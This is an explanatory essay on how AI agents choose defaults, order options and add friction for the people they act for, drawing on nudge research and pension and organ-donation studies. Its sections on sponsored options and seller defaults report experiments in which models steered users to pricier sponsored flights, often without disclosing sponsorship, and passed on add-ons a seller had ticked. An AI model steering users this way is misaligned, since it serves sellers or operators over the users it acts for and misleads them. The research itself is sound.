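# How AI agents should set defaults and friction for the people they act for

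## What it means for an agent to set a default or add friction

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks for a person by taking actions such as searching the web, filling in forms, sending messages and making payments. People usually describe a task in a sentence or two, which almost never specifies everything the task requires, so the agent has to decide the rest. It also has to decide what to show the person and how to present it. An agent that lists three flights with the cheapest on top, or writes "I'll book the 9:40 unless you object", influences the person's decision. Economists, psychologists and lawyers studied this kind of influence in pension forms, shops and websites long before agents existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

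### The basic terms

A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing or just agrees. If an office printer uses both sides of the paper until someone changes the setting, double-sided printing is its default. Agreement matters more for agents than for printers. A waiter who asks "Still water for the table?" has also set a default, because a nod gets still water and anyone who wants tap water has to speak up. People tend to stay with defaults, though how strongly varies considerably by situation.

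Friction is the time, steps or attention needed to take, refuse, change or undo an option. It can help or harm the person who faces it. A bank that sends a code to a customer's phone before paying a new payee adds friction to the payment, which helps protect the customer from theft. Friction that makes it harder for people to get what they want, often to the benefit of whoever set it, is called sludge. For example, a gym might let members sign up online in two minutes but accept cancellations only by post. Sludge can also be unintended. A council form that has the same address box on four different pages probably benefits no one, and the burden on the person filling it in is much the same whether or not anyone intended it.

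Choice architecture is the way options are presented, including their order, wording, preselection and number of steps. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A restaurant owner, for example, decides which dish on the menu gets a box around it, whether the wines run from cheap to expensive or the reverse, and whether the vegetarian dishes have their own page. The owner can change the order but can't avoid having one, since some dish has to come first. An agent that writes to a user about several options also has to put them in some order.

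An active choice presents options with no default and requires the person to pick one to proceed. Some online shops, for example, leave both "delivery" and "collection" unticked at the checkout, and the customer has to tick one before going on. This removes the default but adds some friction, because a customer who would have been happy with either now has to stop and pick. With an agent this friction adds up quickly, and someone who has to answer a questionnaire about a chore has not really delegated it.

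### A contract that is about to end

Suppose a user tells an agent to "sort out my home internet contract before it ends". The user pays £30 a month and the contract has three weeks left. The provider will renew it automatically at £38 if it hears nothing. Another provider sells a similar speed for £27, but switching involves a new router and a weekday visit from an engineer. The user could also cancel and go without, which is sensible for someone who is about to move or has a generous mobile data plan.

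"Sort out" fits all of these. A person could have typed it to get a better price, or only to avoid losing the connection in the middle of a working week. The provider has also already set a default, which is renewal at the higher price. If the agent does nothing, the user gets that default.

There are at least six points at which the agent sets a default of its own or changes the friction around an option:

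1. The agent fills in details that the user left out. The user never mentioned speed, contract length or a budget. If the agent looks only for offers at the present speed, a slower and cheaper plan that would have suited the user never comes up. This is probably the hardest of the six to notice, since the user sees what the search found and seldom what the agent searched for.
2. It puts the options in an order. Renewal might come first because it is the least work, or the £27 offer because it is the cheapest. Cancelling might come last, or drop off the list because the agent assumed that nobody wants to be without internet at home.
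3. It marks one option as recommended. The label could mean cheapest, least trouble or closest to what the user has now, and the user cannot tell which of these it is unless the agent explains.
4. It asks "Shall I go ahead?" The question makes one option the default, because "yes" completes it and anything else takes a sentence of explanation. "Shall I go ahead and renew?" and "Shall I go ahead and switch?" leave the user with the same three options. What differs is the one that is a single word away.
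5. It adds a confirmation step. The agent might renew on one "yes" but ask for two before a switch, once for the new contract and once for ending the old one. It may have a good reason, since a badly timed switch can leave a household offline. It has still made switching more work than renewing.
6. It makes the action easy or hard to stop or undo. Suppose the new contract comes with a period in which the customer can withdraw. An agent that reports the renewal along with the last day for withdrawing, and offers to handle the withdrawal on request, has kept the way back short. An agent that reports only "All sorted!" has told the user nothing false, but the user may not learn of the period until it is over.

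One short message can do several of these things at once. Suppose the agent writes, "Your provider can renew you at £38. There are other offers, but switching means an engineer's visit. Shall I go ahead?" Every statement is true, but the message puts renewal first, gives the drawback of switching without the £27 price, leaves out cancelling, and makes renewal the result of a one-word reply. A user who answers "yes" has agreed to something, but the answer is weak evidence that they compared all three options and preferred renewal.

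### Who set the default

The user cannot tell from that message where the default came from. There are three main possibilities. The model may have chosen renewal during the task. The company that built the product may have set the default in advance, for instance by programming the agent to prefer whatever changes least. Or the user may have set it, through the product's settings or its memory (the notes the system keeps from earlier conversations).

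The difference matters to anyone who wants the default changed. A choice the model makes during a task can come out differently the next time, even with the same request. A rule in the product applies to every user until the company changes it. A setting stays the same until the user finds it and changes it. Much the same is true of friction. A pause before every payment could come from the model's judgment, or from software around the model that blocks the payment until somebody presses a button. Telling the model to stop asking will only help in the first case.

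It is harder to say who set a default when it comes from the agent's memory. Suppose a user once complained about a botched switch between providers, and the system saved a note that this person "prefers to stay with the current provider". A year later, the agent recommends renewal because of that note. The preference is in a sense the user's own, since it came from something they said, but they were complaining and did not mean to set a rule for future contracts. It seems wrong to count this as a default that the user set, at least until they have seen the note and had a chance to delete it.

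Three AI developers have published documents about how their models should behave, which bear on the part that the model settles. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior", which covers how its models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts between them, respect users' freedom and behave safely. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Microsoft's draft code of conduct sets rules for the company's in-house models. In Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, presented the draft as a constitution of sorts for future models.

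These documents cover only some of the defaults that a user meets. OpenAI says the Spec covers the model and not the entire product, and it names custom instructions (standing requests that a user writes once) and memory among the product features that also matter. It adds that the Spec is partly a target, usually set up to three months ahead of what the models do, and that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. Microsoft's code applies only to the company's own MAI models, which Microsoft offers as an alternative to the OpenAI technology it has relied on for years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026). An agent that Microsoft sells but runs on another company's model would presumably fall outside the code. Even when the model picks the default, people still influence the choice. For example, a developer that trains a model to finish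 tasks quickly should expect it to lean towards whichever option is quickest to finish.

The word "default" can also be confusing because it has two meanings. It can mean the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. OpenAI uses it for the assistant's "best guess" behaviour when the user or developer has not specified a preference. It calls these defaults "overridable starting points", and many of them concern things like tone, depth and format.

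Both ideas apply when the agent fills in an unstated detail. OpenAI expects its models to do this on their own in agentic work, while carefully controlling side effects in the real world, and an agent that didn't would probably be of little use. The user then gets the model's best guess at what they want, unless they step in. OpenAI argues that defaults make behaviour predictable, so that people can anticipate what will happen without writing instructions for everything. This works well for tone, because the user can read the result and ask for something else. It works less well for the speed that the agent assumed when it searched for offers, because the user has to find out that the agent made that guess before they can override it.

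### How an agent differs from a web form

Most of what researchers know about defaults and friction comes from people dealing with forms, letters and web pages. A web form is fairly stable. Its designers decide which box comes ticked, many customers see the same page, and a journalist or regulator who dislikes it can take a screenshot. Online shops do test different layouts, and social media companies have long used software to decide which posts each person sees first, but these systems mostly choose among layouts and items that people made beforehand.

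An agent writes a new presentation each time. It orders the options, words the sentences, decides which drawbacks to mention and chooses whether to end on a question. Two neighbours with the same provider and the same request can get differently worded messages with different options on top, and so can one user who asks twice. There may be no page that shows how the agent presents a renewal, so a single screenshot is weak evidence for or against any claim about what it usually does.

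An agent also knows the person it acts for. Bisaha (2026), in *AI agents can save you money*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that people who want the most out of agents have to give up more privacy to technology companies. With access to email and a calendar, the agent in the example could know that the user is home on Tuesdays to let an engineer in, and has put off ringing the provider for most of a year. It could suggest switching, with the visit on a Tuesday, which is better service than any form could give. Or it could discourage the switch by mentioning the engineer's visit first, because this user gives up on anything that needs an appointment. Both messages would seem considerate to the user.

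The third difference is that the agent can carry out the default without any action from the user. A ticked box on an order form normally has no effect until the customer presses "submit". An agent with access to the account can write "I'll renew on Friday unless I hear from you" and then renew on Friday. A user who was ill that week, or who mistook the message for a reminder, now has a new contract. Defaults that take effect when the user stays silent already exist, and the provider in the example has one, but now the user's own assistant can create one for a single person in a sentence and carry it out a few days later.

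The same ability changes friction, and the user may gain a lot. An agent can wait on hold without getting bored, fill in the other provider's forms, compare the small print and write the cancellation letter, so sludge that would have worn a person down may hardly matter. The agent then largely decides how much of the remaining effort falls to the user. If it warns that switching is a hassle when it would do nearly all of the work itself, it discourages the user with friction the user would not face.

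## How an agent arrives at the option it puts first

Suppose an agent reviews internet contracts and then asks, "Shall I go ahead and renew?" It could have put renewal first for several reasons. The user may have said something that suggested it, or the agent's memory may hold a note about staying with the current provider. The provider's website may have had renewal already selected. The model may favor familiar companies because of its training, and the company that runs the agent may earn a commission. Apart from the training, these influences all reach the model as text in the request, the notes, the web page or the system prompt, which holds the operating company's standing instructions and which users don't normally see. One sentence in any of these texts can change which option the agent puts first.

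### The request and the memory

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) opened two product pages for an agent in a test shop and had it put the better product in the cart. In most trials the agent knew nothing about the user's tastes. In one set, with six models, the researchers added a line about the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget," and the agents then chose mainly by the stated preference. When the line said the user valued expert recommendations, the agents almost always bought the product the researchers had promoted, and price and ratings hardly mattered. When it said the user distrusted experts, the promotion lost nearly all its effect. The researchers compare these lines to switches because the agents seldom traded one consideration off against another.

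The request "Sort out my home internet contract" contains no such line. If the user adds "I'm trying to save money", the agent will probably put the £27 offer first and give little weight to the engineer's visit. The old note that this person "prefers to stay with the current provider" could have the opposite effect. A human assistant would probably weigh that note against the £11 a month difference between renewing and switching. The experiment tested lines in the agent's instructions, not in its memory, but a saved note also reaches the model as a sentence about the user, so a similar effect seems likely.

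What the agent knows about the user can also leak to the seller. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, argue that sellers can work out how much a buyer would pay from the way the buyer's agent describes them, even if the agent never mentions a budget. If the agent tells the provider's chatbot that its user works from home and can't be offline, the provider has a good reason not to offer a discount, and the £38 price the agent brings back looks like the market price.

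### What the web page offers

A seller's page has its own order, badges and preselected boxes. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) compared 14 models with people in a game that isolates the influence of such features. Each round has a table of hidden prize values in which each column is a basket. The player can spend points to uncover values one at a time before picking a basket, so a good player uncovers only a few.

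In some rounds the game offered one basket as a default. People chose that basket 51% of the time when it wasn't the default and 88% when it was. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini took the default every time, only 12 percentage points more often than people did. Stronger reasoning models such as GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), an earlier version of the study, people accepted good and bad defaults equally often.

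Taking the default usually raised scores, because the rule behind it tended to pick decent baskets. With a default, people's average score rose from 161 to 175 points, and nearly all the models finished between 175 and 179. These scores don't show whether an agent checked the default or accepted it blindly. Suggestions are a better test, because the game picked the suggested basket at random. When a suggestion came after their first choice, people accepted it 25% of the time, and many of the models accepted it 42% to 77% of the time. Highlighting also misled the models. When the game highlighted a row that wasn't the most useful one to look at, people started there 57% of the time, compared with 95% for GPT-5 Mini and 100% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

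The shopping experiment is closer to what an agent does for a user. It covered 17 models and more than 80,000 trials, and 30 people each made the same kind of choice 50 times. The table shows the percentage-point change in a product's chance of ending up in the cart.

| What set the product apart | People | Agents, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Viewed first | +4 | −35 to +89 |
| Higher customer rating | +5 | +3 to +81 |
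| Lower price | +9 | −1 to +34 |
| Promotional line, such as "best seller" | +10 | −4 to +37 |

Cherep and colleagues treat all of these as biases, which seems too harsh for ratings and price. Someone who sends an agent shopping without further instructions would probably want the better-rated or cheaper product. The effects of order and promotional lines are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano picked whichever product it saw first, almost regardless of other differences, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to pick the second. When both products had the same price and rating, a promotional line raised GPT-4o's chance of picking a product by 62 percentage points. The most effective line called the product a top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. The human figures come from a small group, in which only the effect of the promotional lines was statistically significant.

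The wording around a default matters too. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, had seven models play two games about shared resources. In one, each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a common pool. The researchers filled in a number in advance and measured its pull:

pull = P(model picks the number, with the default shown) − P(model picks it, with no default)

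A pull of 0 means the default had no effect, and a pull near 1 means it changed almost every choice. The average pull in the token game was 0.415 when the sentence ended "select whatever number you prefer" and 0.703 when it ended "you may keep it or choose another". The wording affected individual models much more. With 18 filled in, Llama 3.3 chose 18 almost every time under three of the wordings and almost never under the permissive one.

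The researchers conclude that wording matters more than the choice of model, which seems a little strong given their own numbers. Within any one wording of the token game, the pull varied across models and default values with a standard deviation of about 0.4, which is more than the gap between the weakest and strongest wordings. In the other game, where players contribute to a common fund, two models hardly responded to the default under any wording. Even so, a test with one wording is a poor guide to how the same model will behave with another. The pull was also weaker when the models had three options instead of 31, and choosing an internet contract is more like choosing from the shorter list.

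More reasoning before acting seems to make agents less likely to accept defaults. In the basket game, GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time on its lowest reasoning setting, but at medium effort the models accepted it less often than people did. In 7,000 sessions with five models, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that a listing's position affected the final choice mostly at lower reasoning effort.

More reasoning can strengthen other influences, though. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents, running on six models, use the graphical interface of a simulated online grocery. Each agent picked one product from each of six categories. The shop was either ordinary, had default products or showed cues about what other people chose, and the researchers set reasoning to none or high. High reasoning weakened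 the defaults, mainly in the larger models, and strengthened the social cues, mainly in the smaller ones. An agent on a high setting might untick a provider's two-year term and then choose the plan marked "most popular with households like yours". Reasoning also costs money, and whoever decides how much to use partly decides how much a seller's page influences the agent.

### When the agent passes on a seller's default

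Suppose the £27 provider's order page has a £5-a-month security package already ticked. The agent leaves it ticked and writes, "I found a better deal at £32 a month, including security. Shall I go ahead?" The user may well agree, because that is £6 less than renewing, but it is also £2 more than they pay now and includes a package they didn't ask for.

On the provider's page, the user might have recognised the ticked box as a sales tactic. In the agent's message, the package looks like advice from their own assistant, and they have no way to tell that it came from the seller. It is also the default again, because replying "yes" buys it. There is therefore a good chance that neither the agent nor the user will catch it.

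A seller who wants to influence people has to deal with many kinds of them. But if a large share of customers send agents built on the same few models, the seller can test wordings on those models until one works, without needing to know why it works.

Agents shouldn't reject every default. A provider might preselect keeping the customer's phone number, which most people want, and in the basket game the defaults raised scores. The user needs to know that the seller ticked the box and what the plan costs with it unticked. The agent could write, "It's £27. The provider had added a £5 security package, which I've taken off."

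### Familiar brands and the company's own tools

Even with a plain web page, the model may favour some names over others. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that models recommended well-known brands almost every time when products were otherwise identical. The advantage disappeared as soon as the products differed in quality, and product details then explained 82% of the variation in recommendations. This is fairly reassuring for internet contracts, which differ in price, speed and length, but the agent has to look those details up. If it knows the large provider's fault record and can't find one for the small provider, it may favour the large provider because the name is familiar.

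A model can also favour a type of solution. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests that named no tools. It most often chose to build something itself, and did so in 12 of 20 categories. A developer who asks it for a way to switch features on and off may get custom code and never learn that companies sell this as a service. Something similar happens in the contract example when the list leaves out cancelling.

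Some of a model's apparent preferences come from the product it runs in. *The Quiet Bundling* describes experiments in which coding agents had to add an AI feature to a program and choose which company's AI service it would call. Claude Opus 4.6 chose Anthropic's software kit more than 80% of the time inside Claude Code and 22% of the time outside it. When the researchers added made-up benchmarks that favoured OpenAI, the model still chose Anthropic's kit 88% of the time inside Claude Code, compared with 16% outside it. OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's kit essentially every time, but mostly switched when the prompt described Anthropic's as better.

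The cause seems to have been fairly innocent. Claude Code comes with a list of skills, one of which explains how to work with Anthropic's tools. In at least one recorded chain of reasoning, the model cited that skill's description as a reason to prefer Anthropic, although the description doesn't tell it to. Similarly, if a broadband company's app includes an agent whose instructions describe the company's own plans in detail, the agent may put those plans first without anyone having asked it to.

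### Sponsored options

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. These adverts appear next to answers, but researchers have started to measure how readily models would put paid recommendations in the answers themselves. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. When the user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

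Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. In another test, the user had already picked an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and every model brought up the sponsored alternative at least sometimes. On average, they did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. The researchers found no false statements about the flights.

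To separate a general lean towards sponsors from a response to the money involved, they also fitted this model:

P(recommends sponsored flight) = σ(α + β(c₁ − c₂)/w + γrc₂)

Here c₁ is the price of the ordinary flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns the total into a probability. A high α means that the model tends to favour the sponsored flight regardless of cost or commission. A high β means that it becomes less likely to do so as the extra cost to the user rises, and a high γ means that it becomes more likely to do so as the commission rises. Most models responded to the user's cost, while the size of the commission had a less consistent effect. Merely mentioning sponsors in the prompt may therefore explain much of the tendency to favour them.

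Models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64% of the time) than to those who seemed poor (49%). The sponsored flight was always the more expensive one, so it is hard to tell whether the gap reflects an assumption that rich people don't mind paying more or a tendency to treat them as better targets. Either way, an agent that has seen a high salary in the user's email might present the £38 renewal as reasonable.

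A travel blogger objected more broadly, in View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, that the models did as the prompt asked and that the study didn't show any real product steering its users. The second point is correct, but the first doesn't fully explain the results, since models with the same prompt behaved very differently. When Wu and colleagues told the models to serve only the customer, it helped with many of them, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often.

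*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and two older ones from OpenAI. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The exact rates deserve some caution, because an early version of the team's set-up produced 4.7% where they expected about 65%, due to a technical limit on the model that graded the answers. However, the drop after the table request is too large for that to matter much. A user with an expiring contract could ask for a table of price, length and installation for renewing, switching and cancelling. The people who most need the table may be the least likely to ask for it, since they delegated the chore to avoid comparing contracts.

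Payment can also influence an agent's ranking through the tools the agent uses. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines servers that deliver adverts to agents over the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. If an agent gets its offers from a comparison service that lists paying providers first, it may show the user the same order, even if the agent's own developer has no sponsor.

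What an assistant says about a sponsored product seems to influence people's choices more than where the product appears. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people shopped for books, a fifth of which were sponsored. When the chat assistant just listed sponsored books first, people chose a sponsored book 26.8% of the time, not significantly more than with an ordinary search page. The figure was 55.5% when the assistant actively promoted them, even though the books carried a "Sponsored" label and shoppers knew in advance that the assistant would promote products.

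### Who the agent should work for

That result suggests that disclosure may not be enough. Sally Hubbard, in the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, wants policymakers to ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when they don't. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, think the second option is too weak. Disclosure helps people who have the time and skill to judge it and an alternative to switch to, but an agent's user may never see the options that the agent passed over.

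One proposal would impose a duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client, on the companies that develop and deploy the agent, because software has no legal personhood and no money to pay damages. These companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and could not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They could use a user's data only for the task unless the user agreed to more, and the agent would need express consent before certain high-stakes actions. The duty would cover only the task that the user delegated.

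A duty like this would forbid the broadband company's agent from hiding the £27 offer to protect a commission. But it might not apply to broadband for some time, because the proposal starts with sectors such as health care and finance. Genasci Smith and colleagues also point out that few users would sue to enforce it, because they can't see this kind of steering and usually lose little from it. They want regulators involved, and note that a draft bill from US Senator Mark Warner would ban agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment.

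A duty of loyalty can reasonably start with whether a company takes commissions and what it writes in its system prompt, because the company knows both. AI companies might object that nobody can specify loyalty precisely enough for a system that its own makers don't fully understand. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* answers that such a company has made a case against releasing the agent. That seems too quick, because no developer can promise that a model will never be misled by a badge on a web page, and banning every agent without that guarantee would rule out most useful ones.

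In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect most agents to come from companies that already run search, shopping or social media, and to serve those companies' interests. They propose instead an "agent advocate" that the user controls and that runs on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. To support such agents, they call for public access to computing power and capable open models, common technical standards, and competition rules that stop platforms from shutting them out.

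Cost is an obvious difficulty with advocates. Kapoor and colleagues accept that capable agents will probably be too demanding to run on home devices for some time, so they ask for public computing power. Competition might also solve part of the problem without advocates, if shops and news sites block the platforms' agents or demand terms. And many people may prefer the integrated product. A large company's agent already has access to their calendar, email and saved card, and hundreds of millions of people use the big companies' chatbots although alternatives exist. Kapoor and colleagues reply that there is a spectrum between platform agents and advocates, and that moving towards advocates is worthwhile even if few people end up with a full one. They also concede that a company selling advocates would face the same temptation to make money from its users later.

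Independence removes only some of the bias. An advocate might run on a model like the ten open-weight ones in the flight experiment, which recommended the sponsored flight nearly half the time when the prompt encouraged it. An advocate's prompt would not include that encouragement, so the commission would no longer influence what the agent recommends to the user with the expiring contract. The agent would still have to notice the ticked box for the £5 security package.

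## How a default changes what people choose

If an agent overlooks the ticked box for the £5 security package, the user has to notice it. How likely they are to do so depends on how people treat an option that someone else has selected. Behavioural researchers have studied this for more than twenty years, mostly in pension plans, donor registers and shops. Few experiments have tested defaults set by an AI agent, so expectations about agents rest largely on the older work and its explanations of people's behaviour.

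### Why people keep a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) explains default effects through ease, endorsement and endowment, a framework from Dinner and colleagues. A single default can work through all three.

The most obvious reason people keep a default is that it is easier. Changing it takes physical effort, such as finding the right page and unticking a box, and mental effort. Someone who sees a preselected option may only check whether it is acceptable, whereas an open list would have made them compare options. The user who reads "Shall I go ahead and renew?" might decide that £38 is bearable and never ask about the alternatives.

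Psychological factors can matter a good deal. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) describes an experiment in Afghanistan that randomly assigned employees to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50% top-up on their savings would have. Further experiments suggested that this was mainly because people gave too much weight to the present and found it hard to think through different savings scenarios.

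Effort is only one reason people keep defaults, and agents remove some of it, because the user can type "switch instead" and leave the forms to the agent. But the user still has to decide whether a cheaper contract is worth an engineer's visit, and people hand over chores partly to avoid thinking about them. Users will probably reject an agent's default easily if they already know what they want, but mostly keep it if they would have to work that out.

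People also read a default as advice. They assume that whoever chose it knew more than they do, and that it is therefore probably right for people like them. This effect, called endorsement, depends on who people think set the default and why. Tannenbaum and colleagues found in 2017 that defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever designed the choice.

Endorsement should be strong with a trusted agent, since giving advice is part of its job and it may know the user's budget and calendar. The user's trust also extends to choices the agent didn't make, such as a box the seller had already ticked. By the same reasoning, the effect should shrink if the user learns that the agent earns a commission or copied the seller's selection.

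Endowment means that people treat the default as something they already have and judge the alternatives against it. If renewal is the starting point, switching saves £11 a month but means giving up a free weekday. If the switch is the starting point, renewing gains the weekday but loses £11 a month. People tend to give losses more weight than equal gains, so they tend to favour whichever option they start from. For agents, this predicts that users will be strongly drawn to renewals, repeat orders and existing suppliers, because they already have these things. The effect should be weaker for a first purchase, although just labelling an option the status quo can make it more attractive.

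### Pension plans, at first and a few years later

The best-known field evidence comes from American workplace pensions. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a company that began enrolling new employees automatically and let them opt out. Of these employees, 86% participated, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before the change, who had had longer to sign up. Many of the new employees also kept the default contribution rate and the default fund, although few earlier employees had picked that combination. Madrian and Shea attributed this to inertia (ease) and to employees taking the default as investment advice (endorsement).

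A default that brings in people who would have saved nothing can also hold back people who would have chosen to save more. Similarly, an agent that assumes the user wants to keep their current broadband speed can hold back someone who would have chosen a faster one.

Later studies also found large effects on enrolment, but smaller ones on savings. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, examined nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic annual increases in contributions, or both. Each firm applied the new policy only to people hired after a certain date, so the researchers could compare 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as early research had encouraged, gave an average rise in saving of 2.6% of income, but a fuller calculation gave 0.6%.

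Some causes of the shrinkage are specific to pensions. American employees change jobs often, forfeit employer contributions if they leave too early, and on average cash out 42% of their balance when they leave. The other causes could apply to almost any default. Employees the firm had not enrolled automatically raised their contributions over time and closed much of the gap, and many employees rejected the automatic increases. In a larger group of 21 firms, 43% accepted the increase on the first scheduled date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third.

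Acceptance was about 60% in plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company. Choi and colleagues suggest that the dates may have been more noticeable to employees in their own sample. If so, an agent that gives clear notice before each renewal should expect more users to refuse.

*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) found the same fading in data from more than 100 American plans and a British survey panel. Automatic enrolment had a clear effect on contributions after 12 months, but a weaker one by 36 months. A model of lifetime saving could reproduce this pattern if the time and bother of changing a contribution were equivalent to losing about $250. The policy still made savings considerably less unequal, so people who would otherwise have saved little may benefit a lot even if the average effect is modest.

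These findings are only partly reassuring about agents. An employee with the wrong contribution rate can correct it the next month, and over three years many people do. Someone whose agent has booked the wrong flight or signed a two-year broadband contract may not be able to undo it. The larger short-run effect is therefore probably the better guide to how defaults affect purchases.

People also resist a default that suits them badly, though some resist much less than others. In *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a plan that took 12% of pay by default. The employer matched only contributions above that level, so 12% was probably a poor choice for most employees. A year after joining, 25% of employees were still at the default, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. Those who stayed earned about a third less than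 would otherwise be expected. So even when most people leave a bad default, those who stay may be the ones who can least afford it.

### Organ donation, on the register and in hospital

*Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) compared European countries that presume people consent to donating their organs after death (opt-out) with countries that require them to sign up (opt-in). Between 4% and 28% of people counted as consenting in the four opt-in countries, compared with 86% to nearly 100% in the seven opt-out countries. These countries differ in many other ways, and the opt-out figures mostly count people who did nothing, so the gap is weak evidence of what people wanted.

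Their online experiment is more informative because it changed only the default when asking people whether they would be donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% when they had to opt out and 79% in a neutral version without a default. Most of these people were apparently willing to donate, and the opt-in default kept many of them from agreeing.

An experiment on household appliances had the opposite result. Participants imagined moving to a new apartment and chose between green and standard versions of ten appliances, with the green ones costing a little more each month. They chose an average of 7.5 green appliances when those were preselected, 4.1 when the standard ones were, and 4.7 when they had to answer yes or no for each. People without a default chose much as they did under the standard one, so the green default accounted for most of the difference.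 In both experiments the two defaults led to very different choices, and only the version without a default shows which one changed what people would otherwise have chosen.

The donation figures persuaded several governments to change their laws. To see whether hospitals then got more organs, Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, compared donation in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales before and after each switched to opt-out. Deceased donation was already rising by about 2.7% a year, and they detected no additional increase from the switch.

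Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched to opt-out organ donation between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by 1.2 per million people, or 7%, which could easily be chance. Living donors, who mostly give a kidney, fell by 4.6 per million, or 29%. The researchers' surveys and experiments suggest that this happened because people under an opt-out law were more likely to think there were already enough organs, and so felt less need to volunteer one. Three of the six countries switched in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting transplants, so the exact size of the fall is somewhat uncertain.

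Some researchers are less pessimistic. *Does implementing opt-out solve the organ shortage problem?* compared Argentina and Wales with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of countries that had not changed their laws, and found substantially more donation in both than they would have had without the switch. Güntürkün and colleagues also found clear gains in deceased donation in those two countries, offset by a fall in England. An earlier review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2020), concluded that consent, donation and transplantation are all higher under presumed consent, while treating the default as one factor among many. Opt-out laws have probably helped in some places, but nobody should expect them to work alone.

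A transplant takes more than a name on a donor register. Hospitals need trained staff and a way to coordinate, and relatives often have a say. All six countries in the 2025 comparison at first let families overrule presumed consent. An agent's default usually faces fewer obstacles. If it writes "I'll renew on Friday unless I hear from you" and the user doesn't reply, the contract renews without anyone else's approval. A default of switching provider is more likely to fail, because somebody still has to be at home for the engineer. The same wording will therefore produce more renewals than switches when the agent can renew on its own but needs the user's help to switch.

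### How large the effect is on average

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. To put the results on one scale they used Cohen's d, which for amounts, such as money saved, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. For yes-or-no choices they used an arcsine transformation, whose standard form is:

d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

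Here p₁ is the share of people who choose an option when they have to opt out of it, and p₂ is the share when they have to opt in. In the donor experiment these were 82% and 42%, which gives a d of about 0.86. The average d across all 58 sets was 0.68. Among the yes-or-no choices, on average 27 more people in every hundred chose an option when it was the default.

That figure measures the difference between two opposite defaults, because every comparison was between opting out and opting in. Adding a default to a question that had none could produce nearly all of that difference or hardly any of it, as the donor and appliance experiments show.

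The results also varied widely. Forty-six were positive, ten showed no significant effect and two were negative. Sampling error could explain only about 2% of the variation. Defaults had larger effects on purchases than on other decisions and smaller ones on environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people hold weaker preferences as consumers. Agents do a lot of buying and booking, so their defaults may have larger effects than average.

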